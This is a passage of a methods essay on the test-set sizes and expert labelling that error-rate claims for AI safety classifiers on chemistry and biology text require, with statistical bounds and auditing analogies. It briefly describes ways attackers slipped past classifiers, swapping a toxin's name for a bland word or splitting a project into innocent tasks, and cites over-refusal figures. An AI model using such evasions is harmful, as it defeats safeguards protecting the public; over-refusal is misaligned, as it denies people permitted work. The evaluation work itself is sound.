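# How many labelled items, and how much expert agreement, an error-rate claim for a safety classifier on specialist text requires

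## What an error-rate claim says, and what a test set must supply

A safety classifier is a model that marks text as hazardous or benign, so that its operator can block the text, log it or keep it out of training data. AI developers run these classifiers on questions and documents about chemistry, biology and other subjects where a capable language model could help someone make a weapon, and many publish the classifiers' error rates. To measure an error rate, a developer collects a test set of texts, asks experts to label each one hazardous or benign, and counts how often the classifier disagrees with them. Deciding what the developer can claim from that count is harder, especially for specialist text, meaning text whose hazard only someone trained in the field can judge reliably.

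### What the classifiers do, and what their errors cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, uses classifiers on both prompts and answers. One screens a user's prompt for chemical-weapons content before the language model answers. Another scores the answer piece by piece as the model produces it, and stops it once the score passes a threshold. Written rules define what counts as hazardous. They prohibit producing or formulating a chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but allow school laboratory work and the chemistry of fireworks.

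Other classifiers screen documents before a model is trained on them. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) starts with a list of keywords. Documents that contain at least two of them go to a text classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples.

A classifier that misses a hazardous prompt may let one user get one hazardous answer. Missing hazardous text in training data does longer-lasting damage, because the model keeps what it has learned. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that existing methods struggle to remove such knowledge afterwards without harming the model's other abilities.

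False positives affect chemists, nurses and students. An early prototype of Sharma and colleagues' system refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate they call impractical. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it deliberately sent almost all biology queries to a weaker model because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes a narrower classifier that cut this rerouting by about 85% in the company's own tests. Training-data filters also have false positives, which remove useful science from the training data. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of the main training documents because its designers preferred to delete too much rather than miss something.

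Most classifiers output a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more hazardous text but also flags more benign text. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks anyway a "safety margin". A high false-positive rate does not show that little hazardous text gets through. *SciHazard* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 74.8% of benign science queries and only 54.5% of harmful ones. Those were a language model's own refusals rather than a separate classifier's flags, but a classifier's two error rates also need separate measurements, both at the threshold that the developer will use in practice.

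### The error table

Suppose a classifier for chemistry text will be used on items of which 1% are truly hazardous. Its developer wants to make two claims at 95% confidence: that it misses at most 2% of hazardous items, and that it flags at most 0.5% of benign ones. If its error rates were exactly at both limits, 100,000 items would on average divide as follows.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
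|---|---|---|---|
| Truly hazardous | 980 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 1,000 |
| Truly benign | 495 (false positives) | 98,505 (true negatives) | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,475 | 98,525 | 100,000 |

The miss rate is the share of truly hazardous items that the classifier passes, here 20 of 1,000. Recall is the share of those items that it flags, 98%. The false-positive rate is the share of truly benign items that the classifier flags, 495 of 99,000. Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly hazardous, 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly hazardous, 980 of 1,475, or about 66%. About a third of the flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is half a percent, because benign items outnumber hazardous ones by 99 to 1.

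Overall accuracy is close to useless here, because a program that passed every item would be right 99% of the time and still miss every hazard.

Precision also changes with the mix of hazardous and benign items in the test set. If the developer tests the same classifier on 1,000 of each, it will flag about 980 hazardous items and 5 benign ones, for a precision above 99%. That precision will not hold for real traffic, although the miss rate and the false-positive rate will, as long as the hazardous and the benign test items each resemble the real ones. *Classifier uncertainty*, a methods paper on how to report classifier performance, keeps prevalence separate from these two rates for this reason, so that users can enter the prevalence of the setting where they will use the classifier.

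The same caution applies to the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which developers often report alone. Chen and colleagues give an F1 of 0.96 for their best classifier. A classifier with that score could have a miss rate anywhere from zero to nearly 8%.

The table also shows why misses take more work to measure than false alarms. Someone who checks the 1,475 flagged items learns the precision but nothing about the 20 misses, which are all among the 98,525 items that the classifier passed, at a rate of about one in 4,900. Chen and colleagues reviewed samples of the documents that their filter had flagged and found that they did match the hazardous content they wanted to remove. This is good evidence about precision, but it doesn't establish the miss rate. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a study that sorts security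 incidents into categories, used 323 hand-checked classifications to help measure precision, but needed a reviewer to go through 1,200 incidents to measure recall.

### No errors in 50 items

If the developer runs the chemistry classifier on 50 hazardous items and it flags all 50, the measured miss rate is 0%. This point estimate, the single value that best fits the result, looks comfortably better than the 2% the developer wants to claim.

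But a classifier that missed 2% of hazardous items would also get through 50 of them without an error about 36% of the time, and one that missed 5% would do so about 8% of the time. The chance of an error-free run falls to 5% when the true miss rate is about 5.8%. That rate is the upper bound at 95% confidence, meaning the largest miss rate still compatible with the result. Certifying an error rate means stating such a bound. The 95% describes the method, which sets a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. With no errors on 50 items, a developer can therefore certify a miss rate of at most 5.8%. The claim of 2% may well be true, but the test was too small to show it.

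If the classifier flags none of 50 benign items, the upper bound on its false-positive rate is also 5.8%, more than eleven times the 0.5% that the developer claims.

*Classifier uncertainty* gives a similar example from forensics. The classifier predicts whether a cocaine sample is of high purity, which in some countries may count as evidence of intent to traffic. It recognised all 26 high-purity samples in its test set, but the paper's 95% interval for the true-positive rate runs from 89% to almost 100%, so the method could be missing about one high-purity sample in nine. (The interval is Bayesian, so it is constructed slightly differently from the upper bound above.) The test set had only eight low-purity samples. The classifier got six right, and the interval for the false-positive rate runs from 5% to 57%.

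Such small tests are common. The paper collects 24 published classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine, with test sets of 8 to 350 samples, and reports that the original publications quantified the uncertainty for only one of them. Its examples came from an image search limited to small test sets, so they are not a representative sample of the literature, but they do show that studies with small test sets and no uncertainty estimate can pass peer review.

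### Three conditions for a sound claim

A test set can support a certified error rate if it has enough items, its labels are nearly always right, and its items come from the population the claim is about. Exceeding one of these requirements does not make up for falling short on another.

A test set needs enough hazardous items to estimate the miss rate and enough benign items to estimate the false-positive rate. If the developer of the chemistry classifier draws 10,000 items at random, about 100 will be hazardous, and only those 100 can be used to estimate the miss rate.

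A classifier's error rate is measured against expert labels because nobody can compare its output with the truth directly, and those labels can be wrong. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports an 11% error rate for its best classifier, measured against labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for reading a language model's internal features. The 11% is therefore the rate at which the classifier disagrees with that tool. Expert labels are presumably better, but the claims they have to support are also much tighter. Suppose an expert labels 50 items hazardous, but one is actually benign. If the classifier correctly passes that item and catches the other 49, its measured miss rate is 2%, and the labelling mistake has used up the developer's entire allowance for misses. Labelling errors can also make the classifier look better than it is, because when it and the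 expert overlook the same dangerous detail, the test records a correct pass.

The population is the easiest of the three to get wrong without noticing. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of Claude.ai conversations, blocked a further 3.4% of users' chemistry questions, and flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions from a benchmark called GPQA. These figures all describe the same system, so a developer who promised a rate of at most 0.5% would have to specify which population it covers. The way a team gathers benign items determines that population, sometimes unintentionally. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses 895 harmless chemistry queries, initially selected using more than 80 chemistry keywords. Those queries are useful for finding false alarms among people who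 write about chemistry, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often an ordinary user will meet one.

Developers often have no real hazardous items to test on. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had language models write both the harmful and the harmless test texts. A classifier built by prompting a large model scored best on these texts. But when they added it as a second stage to their filter for real training documents, the model trained on the filtered documents scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than the one trained without any filter. They suggest that the real documents differed from the synthetic ones. Anthropic saw a similar gap with its classifier for nuclear-weapons text, where real conversations often fell into grey areas that the synthetic data had missed.

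Hostile users are a separate population. Some of the people Sharma and colleagues paid to attack their system got answers by replacing a toxin's name with a bland general word. A miss rate measured on plainly worded questions does not predict how often such substitutions will work.

### Why specialist text is the hard case

Almost any adult can judge whether a message is an insult, but it takes a chemist to judge whether a synthesis route is workable or whether a paragraph adds anything to what textbooks contain. Few chemists have both the right training and the time to label thousands of items, and having a second chemist label every item doubles the labelling cost.

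Rarity makes this worse, because at a prevalence of 1% a chemist has to read about 10,000 randomly drawn items to find 100 hazardous ones, which takes more than 800 hours at five minutes an item. Real prevalence may be far lower. In September 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic had reviewed 30 days of activity and identified about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning biology. It could not be certain whether the people involved intended harm, so even these cases lack a secure reference label. Developers write or generate hazardous items to get round the shortage, and then have to show that these items behave like real ones.

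Whether a text is hazardous often depends on a detail, or on something outside the text. Anthropic notes, in explaining its biology safeguards, that makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake venom. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) lists the false alarms of a biosecurity classifier: a protein from tick saliva that researchers use in work on anticoagulants, an antimicrobial peptide, and a bacterial protein of interest to inflammation research. The classifier's misses came from the same ambiguity. Items that are hard for a classifier to judge are likely to be hard for experts too, and the wrong labels will then be concentrated among the items that determine the error rate.

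Context can also extend over many messages. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes how someone could split a dangerous project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. An expert who saw the tasks one at a time would correctly pass each of them. The developer therefore has to decide what an item is before counting. The classifier in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* judges each turn of a conversation separately, and in a test with multi-turn attacks it had caught 51.1% of them after the first turn and 97.8% by the third. Its miss rate is therefore about half if each opening message is an item, although some of those openings were harmless in themselves, and about 2% if each conversation is an item.

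## How many items a bound requires: the mathematical results

### The zero-error rule

Once a developer has decided what counts as one item, a short calculation gives the smallest test that can support a claim. Suppose a classifier misses a share p of all hazardous items. If the developer draws n hazardous items independently and at random, the classifier catches every one of them with probability (1 − p)^n. To certify a limit p at 95% confidence, the developer needs n to be so large that a classifier exactly at the limit would get through without a miss at most 5% of the time:

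(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 2%, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(0.98) is −0.0202. Their ratio is 148.3, so the developer needs 149 items. The same formula works for false positives, with benign items in place of hazardous ones.

| Error rate to certify | Items needed at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 |
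| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 460 | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

All these counts assume that the classifier makes no errors on the test. Halving the error-rate bound doubles the number of items required, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases it by only about half.

The 95% column can be approximated with what statisticians call the rule of three. Since 2.996 is almost 3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is almost −p for small p, n is roughly 3/p. Equivalently, if n items produce no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. For the 50 items in the earlier example, this gives 6%, compared with an exact bound of 5.8%. The approximation is cautious because it always slightly overestimates the bound.

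Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that any method that certifies a limit after a clean run needs at least the number of items given above to be valid whatever the true error rate. With fewer items, a classifier just over the limit would produce a clean run more than 5% of the time. A Bayesian analysis can use fewer, but only by assuming something about the error rate before the test. The flat prior in *Classifier uncertainty*, which treats every error rate as equally likely, saves exactly one item. A prior that favours low error rates saves more, but the claim then rests partly on that prior.

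Showing that the chemistry classifier meets its limits of 2% for misses and 0.5% for false positives requires 149 hazardous items with no misses and 598 benign items with no false flags, or 747 labels in all. Each claim has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the risk that at least one is wrong can reach nearly 10%. If the developer wants 95% confidence in both together, the simplest method is to allow each a 2.5% risk, which raises the counts to 183 and 736.

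### When the test finds errors

If the classifier misses one of the 149 hazardous items, its measured miss rate is only 0.7%, but the developer can no longer claim that the true miss rate is below 2%.

The standard bound for this case is the one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the highest error rate at which the chance of seeing as few errors as the test found, or fewer, is still at least 5%. With k errors in n items, the developer solves

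Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. With no errors the sum has only its first term, (1 − p)^n, and the result is the zero-error rule again. One miss in 149 gives an upper bound of 3.1%.

The next table, at 95% confidence, has the number of items that the developer needs when the test does find errors.

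| Error rate to certify | No errors found | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A single error raises the number of items required by almost 60%. Once errors are common, the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, more slowly than the bound for an error-free run, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Classifier uncertainty* gives a rule of thumb that a 95% interval is narrower than 2/√n. With a hundred items, the interval can therefore be nearly 20 percentage points wide, and a developer who reports a rate to a tenth of a percentage point would need several million items to justify the last digit.

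A developer who finds one miss in 149 items cannot validly label 87 more and use the entry for 236 items with one error, because this gives the classifier a second chance to pass that the calculation does not include. A classifier with a true miss rate of 2% passes the first test 4.9% of the time. It fails the first test and passes the extended one another 2.6% of the time, so the real risk of a false claim is 7.5%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow a test to continue based on earlier labels only if its designer wrote the stopping rule beforehand and proved the bound for that rule.

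If the developer studies the missed item and retrains the classifier, it cannot use the old labels to certify the new version, because it built that version with knowledge of them. Even knowing only that the first version failed gives the developer some information about those labels. The new version therefore needs fresh items, and with specialist text, obtaining them can be the largest cost.

Choosing a threshold after seeing the results is another way to use the same labels twice. A developer who wants valid bounds for ten thresholds at once can split the 5% risk ten ways, which raises the requirement for a 2% bound from 149 items to 263 per threshold. Another method needs fewer items if the target is fixed in advance. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so it can only reduce the miss rate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore test settings in order, starting with the one that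 flags the most, stop at the first failure and keep the last setting that passed. Each test can use the full 5%, because a false claim requires the first setting that is truly over the limit to pass its test, and that happens at most 5% of the time.

### The chance that a good classifier fails

Although the 149-item test rarely passes a bad classifier, it often fails classifiers that meet the claimed limit. If the true miss rate is 1%, half the claimed limit, the chance of 149 catches in a row is 0.99^149, or 22%, so the classifier fails the test 78% of the time.

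A test's power is the chance that it confirms a true claim. The 149-item test has 47% power when the true miss rate is 0.5%, and reaches 80% only when the true rate is about 0.15%. A developer who counts on the test finding no misses is therefore assuming that the true miss rate is about one-thirteenth of the claimed maximum.

The benign half of the test has the same weakness. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 0.25% has a 22% chance of producing no false flags on 598 benign items. If both of its error rates are half the claimed limits, it has about a 5% chance of passing both halves of the test.

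A larger test that allows some misses solves this problem. With about 970 hazardous items, the developer can allow 12 misses and still certify a miss rate of at most 2%, and a classifier that misses 1% would pass about 82% of the time. This test is six and a half times the minimum of 149 hazardous items, the smallest number that can support the claim. The closer the true miss rate is to the limit, the more items the test needs, so a developer should estimate the rate roughly from development data before fixing the size of the final test. Published minimum sample sizes seldom make clear that a developer with an ordinary good classifier needs several times the minimum.

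### What rare hazards cost

At the running example's prevalence of 1%, an expert has to label about 14,900 randomly drawn items to find an average of 149 hazardous ones, which takes about 1,240 hours at the same five minutes an item. A sample of that size contains fewer than 149 about half the time, so the developer needs about 17,000 items to be 95% sure of finding enough. The more forgiving test, which requires 970 hazardous items, would take about 97,000 labels. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the numbers of labels and hours are ten times higher.

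The benign items cost almost nothing extra, since a random sample of 14,900 contains more than 14,700 of them.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from flagged items alone cannot bound a classifier's misses, however many the developer collects. Developers looking for a cheaper method would naturally start with those items, because hazards are plentiful there. The proof covers any filter that decides which documents go on to human review, as in a lawsuit or a survey of medical studies, and a safety classifier has the same structure.

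The proof compares a world in which every item the classifier passed is benign with one in which every item it passed is hazardous. The flagged items and their labels are identical in both, so a developer who looks only at them must arrive at the same bound in both. To be valid in the second world, that bound must allow for all the passed items being hazardous, which makes it too loose to be useful in the first.

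By the same reasoning, a developer can easily build a test set that understates the miss rate. If the developer collects real hazardous prompts by reviewing what the deployed classifier has flagged, that classifier's measured miss rate on them will be zero, because the collection contains nothing it missed. The measured miss rate of a new version that resembles the old one will also be too low.

### From a missed share to a miss rate

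Any valid estimate of the misses therefore has to include labels from the unflagged pool, the items that the classifier passed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review and leaves 70,000 unflagged. An expert reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged sentences and finds none relevant.

The statement about recall depends on two separate bounds, so for 95% confidence the 5% risk is split equally between them, 2.5% each. For the unflagged pool, the zero-error formula gives 1 − 0.025^(1/300), or 1.22%, which is about 856 missed sentences out of 70,000. A slightly more exact calculation, which accounts for the expert never drawing the same sentence twice, gives 853, or 0.853% of the corpus.

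That figure is a share of all text. To get the miss rate, the developer must divide the number of missed sentences by the number of relevant ones, which is also unknown. In the example, the expert also reads 500 flagged sentences and finds 100 relevant ones, which supports a lower bound of 4,983 relevant sentences among the 30,000 flagged. With at most 853 missed, recall is at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85.3%, so the filter may be missing up to 14.7% of what it should catch. This result depends heavily on a few labels. If one of the 300 unflagged sentences had been relevant, the bound on missed sentences would have risen to 1,287 and the lower bound on recall would have fallen to about 79%. With two, the bounds would have been 1,668 and about 75%.

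The gap between the two ways of stating the result grows as hazards become rarer, because

miss rate = missed share of all text / prevalence.

If 1% of the items in a corpus are hazardous and a test shows that missed hazards make up at most 0.5% of the corpus, the classifier could still be missing half of all hazards. A developer who reports only that "less than 1% of documents are missed hazards" may have shown nothing, since at 1% prevalence a program that flagged nothing would nearly meet the same standard.

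The chemistry classifier is in this position. Suppose experts review all 1,475 flagged items and 300 of the 98,525 that the classifier passed. They find 980 hazardous items among those flagged. Only 20 of the passed items are hazardous, so the 300 will very probably contain none. If so, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the passed items are hazardous, which allows for up to about 980 misses. The best bound the developer can certify on the miss rate is therefore about 50%, although the true rate is 2%.

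To bring the bound down to 2%, the developer would have to show that the unflagged pool contains no more than 20 hazardous items. This takes a random sample of about 13,100 unflagged items, none of them hazardous. Adding the 1,475 flagged items brings the total to nearly 14,600 labels, only slightly fewer than the 14,900 needed when sampling at random from all items. Sampling only the unflagged pool saves labels in proportion to the share of items the classifier flags. The saving was 30% in the paper's example, where 300 labels were enough instead of 431, but it is almost nothing for a classifier that flags 1.5% of its traffic. The chemistry classifier would also fail this test about 94% of the time, because the 13,100 items would include at least one of its 20 misses.

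Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that no sampling method entirely avoids this labelling requirement. Suppose the developer wants to show that fewer than m of the N items in the unflagged pool are hazardous. Suppose also that someone hides m hazardous items at random in an otherwise clean pool. An expert who reads T items finds a hidden one with probability at most mT/N. If she finds none, she has seen only what she would have seen in the clean pool, so a procedure that certifies the clean pool will certify this one too. For the procedure to make that mistake at most 5% of the time and still certify a clean pool at least 95% of the time, the expert must read at least 0.9 × N/m items on average.

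The result covers procedures that choose each item based on the labels so far, and even those that label every flagged item. For the chemistry classifier, any procedure it covers must label a minimum of about 4,200 unflagged items. Simple random sampling needs about three times as many, so a more efficient design might save some labels.

A developer can avoid this minimum by testing on 149 hazardous items from another source, such as questions written by chemists, instead of searching for hazardous items. The statistical guarantee then covers only hazards like those items. This is probably still the better choice for many safety classifiers, because otherwise experts would have to spend thousands of hours reading harmless text.

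All these theorems assume that every expert label is correct, although one has an extension to imperfect labels. A separate result covers rewording by bounding how often a declared set of variants escapes the classifier.

### Exact and approximate intervals

Many developers and researchers use the Wald interval, the one in most textbooks, instead of the exact bound. It is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). This works well for an opinion poll in which half the people say yes. It fails for a classifier with very few errors, because the expression under the root approaches zero as the error rate does, and a classifier with a perfect score gets an interval of zero width.

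In *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems*, a technical note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Flater (2019) warns that users may mistake this for certainty. In December 2018, the first Google result for such intervals was a calculator with this fault. He gives the example of a medical test with one positive result, which is correct, so its measured precision is 100%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the precision runs from 3% to 100%, and it stays that wide however many other patients test negative, because precision is calculated only from positive results.

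The one-sided Wald bound on the miss rate is still too low when a classifier misses one item in 149. The Wald bound is 1.8%, whereas the exact bound is 3.1%. A developer who relied on the Wald bound would therefore claim a miss rate under 2%, which the exact bound does not support.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, used simulation to measure how often such intervals contain the true rate. Anglin set a true rate between 50% and 95%, drew many random test sets of 10 to 250 items, and calculated a two-sided 95% interval from each by several methods. With a sound method, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

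When true recall was 95%, the Wald interval contained it 66% of the time with 20 positive items and 40% of the time with 10. With 10 items, the classifier catches all of them 60% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to the single value of 100%, which misses the true value of 95%.

The basic bootstrap did no better, with 66% and 38%. In a bootstrap, the analyst draws thousands of new test sets from the original, with repetition, and measures how much the result varies. If the original contains no errors, none of the new sets can either, so the results cannot show that errors are possible.

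Three formulas performed well even with 10 items. The Clopper-Pearson interval contained the true value at least 95% of the time, as its construction guarantees. The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate towards one half, dropped to 89% in its worst case but usually stayed close to 95%. The Agresti-Coull interval, a similar but simpler method that adds two successes and two failures before applying the Wald formula, never fell below 92.5%. Anglin also fixed the bootstrap by adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the test set before resampling. This version is useful for the F1 score, which is not a simple proportion and so has no exact formula.

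Statisticians have long known that the Wald interval is unreliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found its behaviour chaotic and wrote that the usual textbook advice on when it is safe to use "cannot be trusted". They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for small samples, and Agresti-Coull for larger ones. Anglin prefers Agresti-Coull as a default.

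These recommendations are for researchers who want a fair range around an estimate, which is a different task from certifying a limit. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes a choice between an interval that reaches its stated confidence at every true rate and a shorter one that reaches it only on average. To keep its guarantee, the exact interval must be wider or use more items. An average over all possible rates gives little assurance to someone who must rely on a claim about one classifier, because that classifier's true rate may be one at which the shorter interval falls well below its stated confidence.

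In the running example, a one-sided Wilson bound would let the developer claim a miss rate of at most 2% after 133 clean items, only 16 fewer than the 149 the exact method requires. But a classifier that misses 2% passes a 133-item test 6.8% of the time, so the claim would have 93% confidence instead of the stated 95%. Saving 16 labels is a poor reason to accept that. Approximate methods can also be stricter than the exact one. After 149 clean items, the Agresti-Coull formula gives a one-sided bound of 2.8%, well above the exact 2.0%.

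Most of the waste that people attribute to exact bounds comes from badly chosen test sizes. With 149 items, the actual risk of a false claim at a 2% miss rate is 4.9%, just under the 5% allowed. With 200 items, the test still permits no misses, because permitting one requires 236. The risk falls to 1.8%, which is lower than required, so the 51 extra labels only make the test harder to pass. Developers can avoid this by choosing a size at which the permitted number of errors goes up.

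Anglin's simulations stop at a true rate of 95%, below the 98% and 99.5% that the chemistry classifier must reach, and they test two-sided intervals. They are good evidence against the Wald interval and the plain bootstrap, whose faults get worse as errors get rarer, but they don't show which approximation is best for a tight one-sided claim. The exact bound is the safer choice for such a claim.

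The study also points out that a recall figure may rest on very few items. Estimating a recall of 90% to within five percentage points, with 90% confidence, requires 99 positive items. If a quarter of all texts are positive, the researcher has to label 396 texts to find that many. At the 1% prevalence of the running example, the researcher would have to label 9,900, and the estimate would still be much too imprecise to support a 2% claim.

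Every formula in this section assumes that the items are independent. Anglin simulated items that come in groups, as when one person writes many of the texts. The classifier's accuracy averaged 90% and varied moderately between simulated authors. With about 30 texts per author and between 5 and 50 authors, an Agresti-Coull interval that ignored the grouping contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. The same formula had worked well on independent texts.

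A correction that replaces the number of texts with a smaller effective number brought the success rate back to about 95%, but widened the intervals. Spreading the texts over more authors helps more. With 400 texts and the same moderate differences between authors, the corrected interval is about ±4 percentage points if each author contributes 10 texts and about ±9 points if each contributes 50. A developer who commissions hazardous test questions from chemists should therefore ask many chemists for a few questions each.

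## How auditors set and read sample sizes: accounting, detector testing and legal document review

Financial auditors have much the same problem as the developer of a safety classifier. They can examine only a small part of a company's records and must judge from it how often the rest are wrong. The US accounting profession accepted statistical sampling for this in 1962. Auditors read the binomial bounds from printed tables, and much of their guidance covers questions the formula doesn't answer, such as what counts as an error and what to do when they find one.

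### Attribute sampling, step by step

*Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), describes attribute sampling, which auditors use to estimate how often a company's staff depart from a control procedure, such as stamping every invoice "Paid" after paying it.

The auditor first defines a deviation, here a paid invoice without the stamp. The guide rejects looser wording such as "lack of effective cancellation of supporting documents", because the company's procedure does not require such cancellation.

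Next the auditor must choose a population in which the deviations could appear. To check that a company bills every shipment, the auditor has to sample shipments, because a sample of bills would never reveal an unbilled one. Similarly, a sample of flagged items never reveals a classifier's misses. The list of items must also be complete. If someone has removed vouchers from the filing cabinet, the result applies only to the vouchers that are left.

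Then the auditor sets three numbers. The risk of overreliance is the chance that the sample leads the auditor to rely on a control more than is justified; a 5% risk corresponds to 95% confidence. The tolerable rate is the highest deviation rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. The guide's illustrative values range from 2–7% for a very important control to 11–20% for one that matters little. The expected rate is the auditor's estimate of the true deviation rate, based on last year's results and the general state of the company's controls.

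These three numbers determine the sample size. The first two columns below come from the guide and use a tolerable rate of 5% and a 5% risk of overreliance. The other columns follow from the binomial formula.

| Expected rate | Sample size | Deviations allowed | Chance of passing if the expected rate is right | Chance of passing a 59-item test with none allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
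| 1% | 93 | 1 | 76% | 55% |
| 1.5% | 124 | 2 | 71% | 41% |
| 2% | 181 | 4 | 70% | 30% |
| 2.5% | 234 | 6 | 63% | 22% |
| 3% | 361 | 11 | 60% | 17% |

The last column shows why auditors consider the expected deviation rate when they set the sample size. A satisfactory control often fails with a 59-item sample, as a good classifier does in the 149-item test. The larger samples allow for the deviations the auditor expects, although a satisfactory control still fails about a quarter to two-fifths of the time.

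Population size has little effect on the sample size required. With an expected rate of 1%, the auditor needs 93 items from a population of 100,000 and 87 from a population of 500.

The auditor then picks items at random and examines them. Picking at regular intervals can produce an unrepresentative sample. If a payroll lists crews of ten with the leader first, taking every tenth name selects either only leaders or none. An item the auditor cannot examine, for example because the document is missing, ordinarily counts as a deviation.

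### From the sample to a decision

Suppose the auditor has tested 500 invoices and will tolerate a deviation rate of 1%. McGraw Hill reprints the AICPA's evaluation table, which gives the upper limit on the true deviation rate for each result. At a 5% risk of overreliance, the limits for 500 invoices are as follows.

| Deviations found in 500 items | Rate in the sample | Upper limit on the true rate |
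|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% |

With no deviations, the auditor can rely on the control. One deviation raises the limit to 0.95%, which rounds to the tolerable rate. Two raise it above the tolerable rate, although the rate in the sample is still less than half the tolerable rate. Accepting a 10% risk lowers the limits for zero, one and two deviations to 0.5%, 0.8% and 1.1%, so two deviations would still be too many.

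The auditor also finds out whether an unexpected deviation came from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or fraud, and investigates more widely if there are signs of fraud. If the upper limit is above the tolerable rate, the auditor usually stops relying on that control and either tests another one or examines more of the transactions directly. According to the AICPA guide, this is generally more efficient than testing additional items in the hope of a better result.

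Auditors who want the option of continuing to sample can use a sequential plan, which takes the sample in stages, each depending on the results so far. A confidence sequence is more flexible. It is an interval that keeps its stated confidence however often the examiner looks at the results, but it requires a larger sample. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a simulated audit of 30,908 image labels, 8.09% of them wrong, typically took about 1,400 checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. A sample of fixed size would need a little over 700.

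### Housing audits and radiation detectors

HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), an appendix to the audit guide of the US housing department's inspector general, sets the expected exception rate at zero. For an important requirement, the auditor tests at least 65 items if the tolerable rate is 5%, or at least 35 if it is 10%. Any exception indicates noncompliance. The auditor investigates its cause, assesses its seriousness and reports it, but does not need to extend the sample.

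This suits an auditor whose job is to report violations, because each one matters whatever the overall rate. It is a harsh way to certify a rate, since an organisation that gets 1% of its files wrong has a 48% chance of at least one exception in a sample of 65. For small populations the rule is too lenient. It requires only 20 items from a population of 100, and a sample with no exceptions would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with 12 exceptions in the population.

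Buyers of radiation detectors face a trade-off that the housing rule does not address. A false alarm at a border crossing can mean unpacking a container, and officers who hear too many may start to ignore real alarms. US standards therefore commonly allow at most one false alarm per 1,000 occupancies, where an occupancy is one vehicle, package or person in the detection zone. *False Alarm Testing for Radiation Detection Systems* (Leber and Pibida, 2020), a technical note from the US standards institute, lists tests that would demonstrate this rate at 95% confidence. The smallest requires 2,995 occupancies with no false alarms, and the largest allows ten false alarms in 16,959 occupancies.

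All of these tests limit the buyer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad detector, to 5%. They differ in the maker's risk, the chance that a good detector fails. A detector with half the permitted false-alarm rate fails the shortest test 78% of the time and the longest about 23%. Leber and Pibida advise calculating both risks beforehand, then setting the number of trials and permitted alarms and not changing either.

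Choosing the number of trials and allowed false alarms by feel can make a test too lenient. For example, if a test meant to show a false-alarm rate of at most 10% uses 30 trials and allows one false alarm, a detector just over the limit would pass 18% of the time. To bring that below 5% while still allowing one false alarm, the experimenter needs 46 trials.

An AI developer that tests its own classifier both makes the product and designs the test. Most of the people who bear the buyer's risk (the risk that a bad classifier passes) are outside the company, so they have an interest in seeing the acceptance rule before the results.

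### Checking a document classifier in a lawsuit

Legal document review comes closest to the problem of testing a safety classifier. In US litigation, a party may have to search millions of documents for relevant ones, and lawyers use classifiers to decide which documents people should read. The lawyers then have to show that the discarded documents contain few relevant ones.

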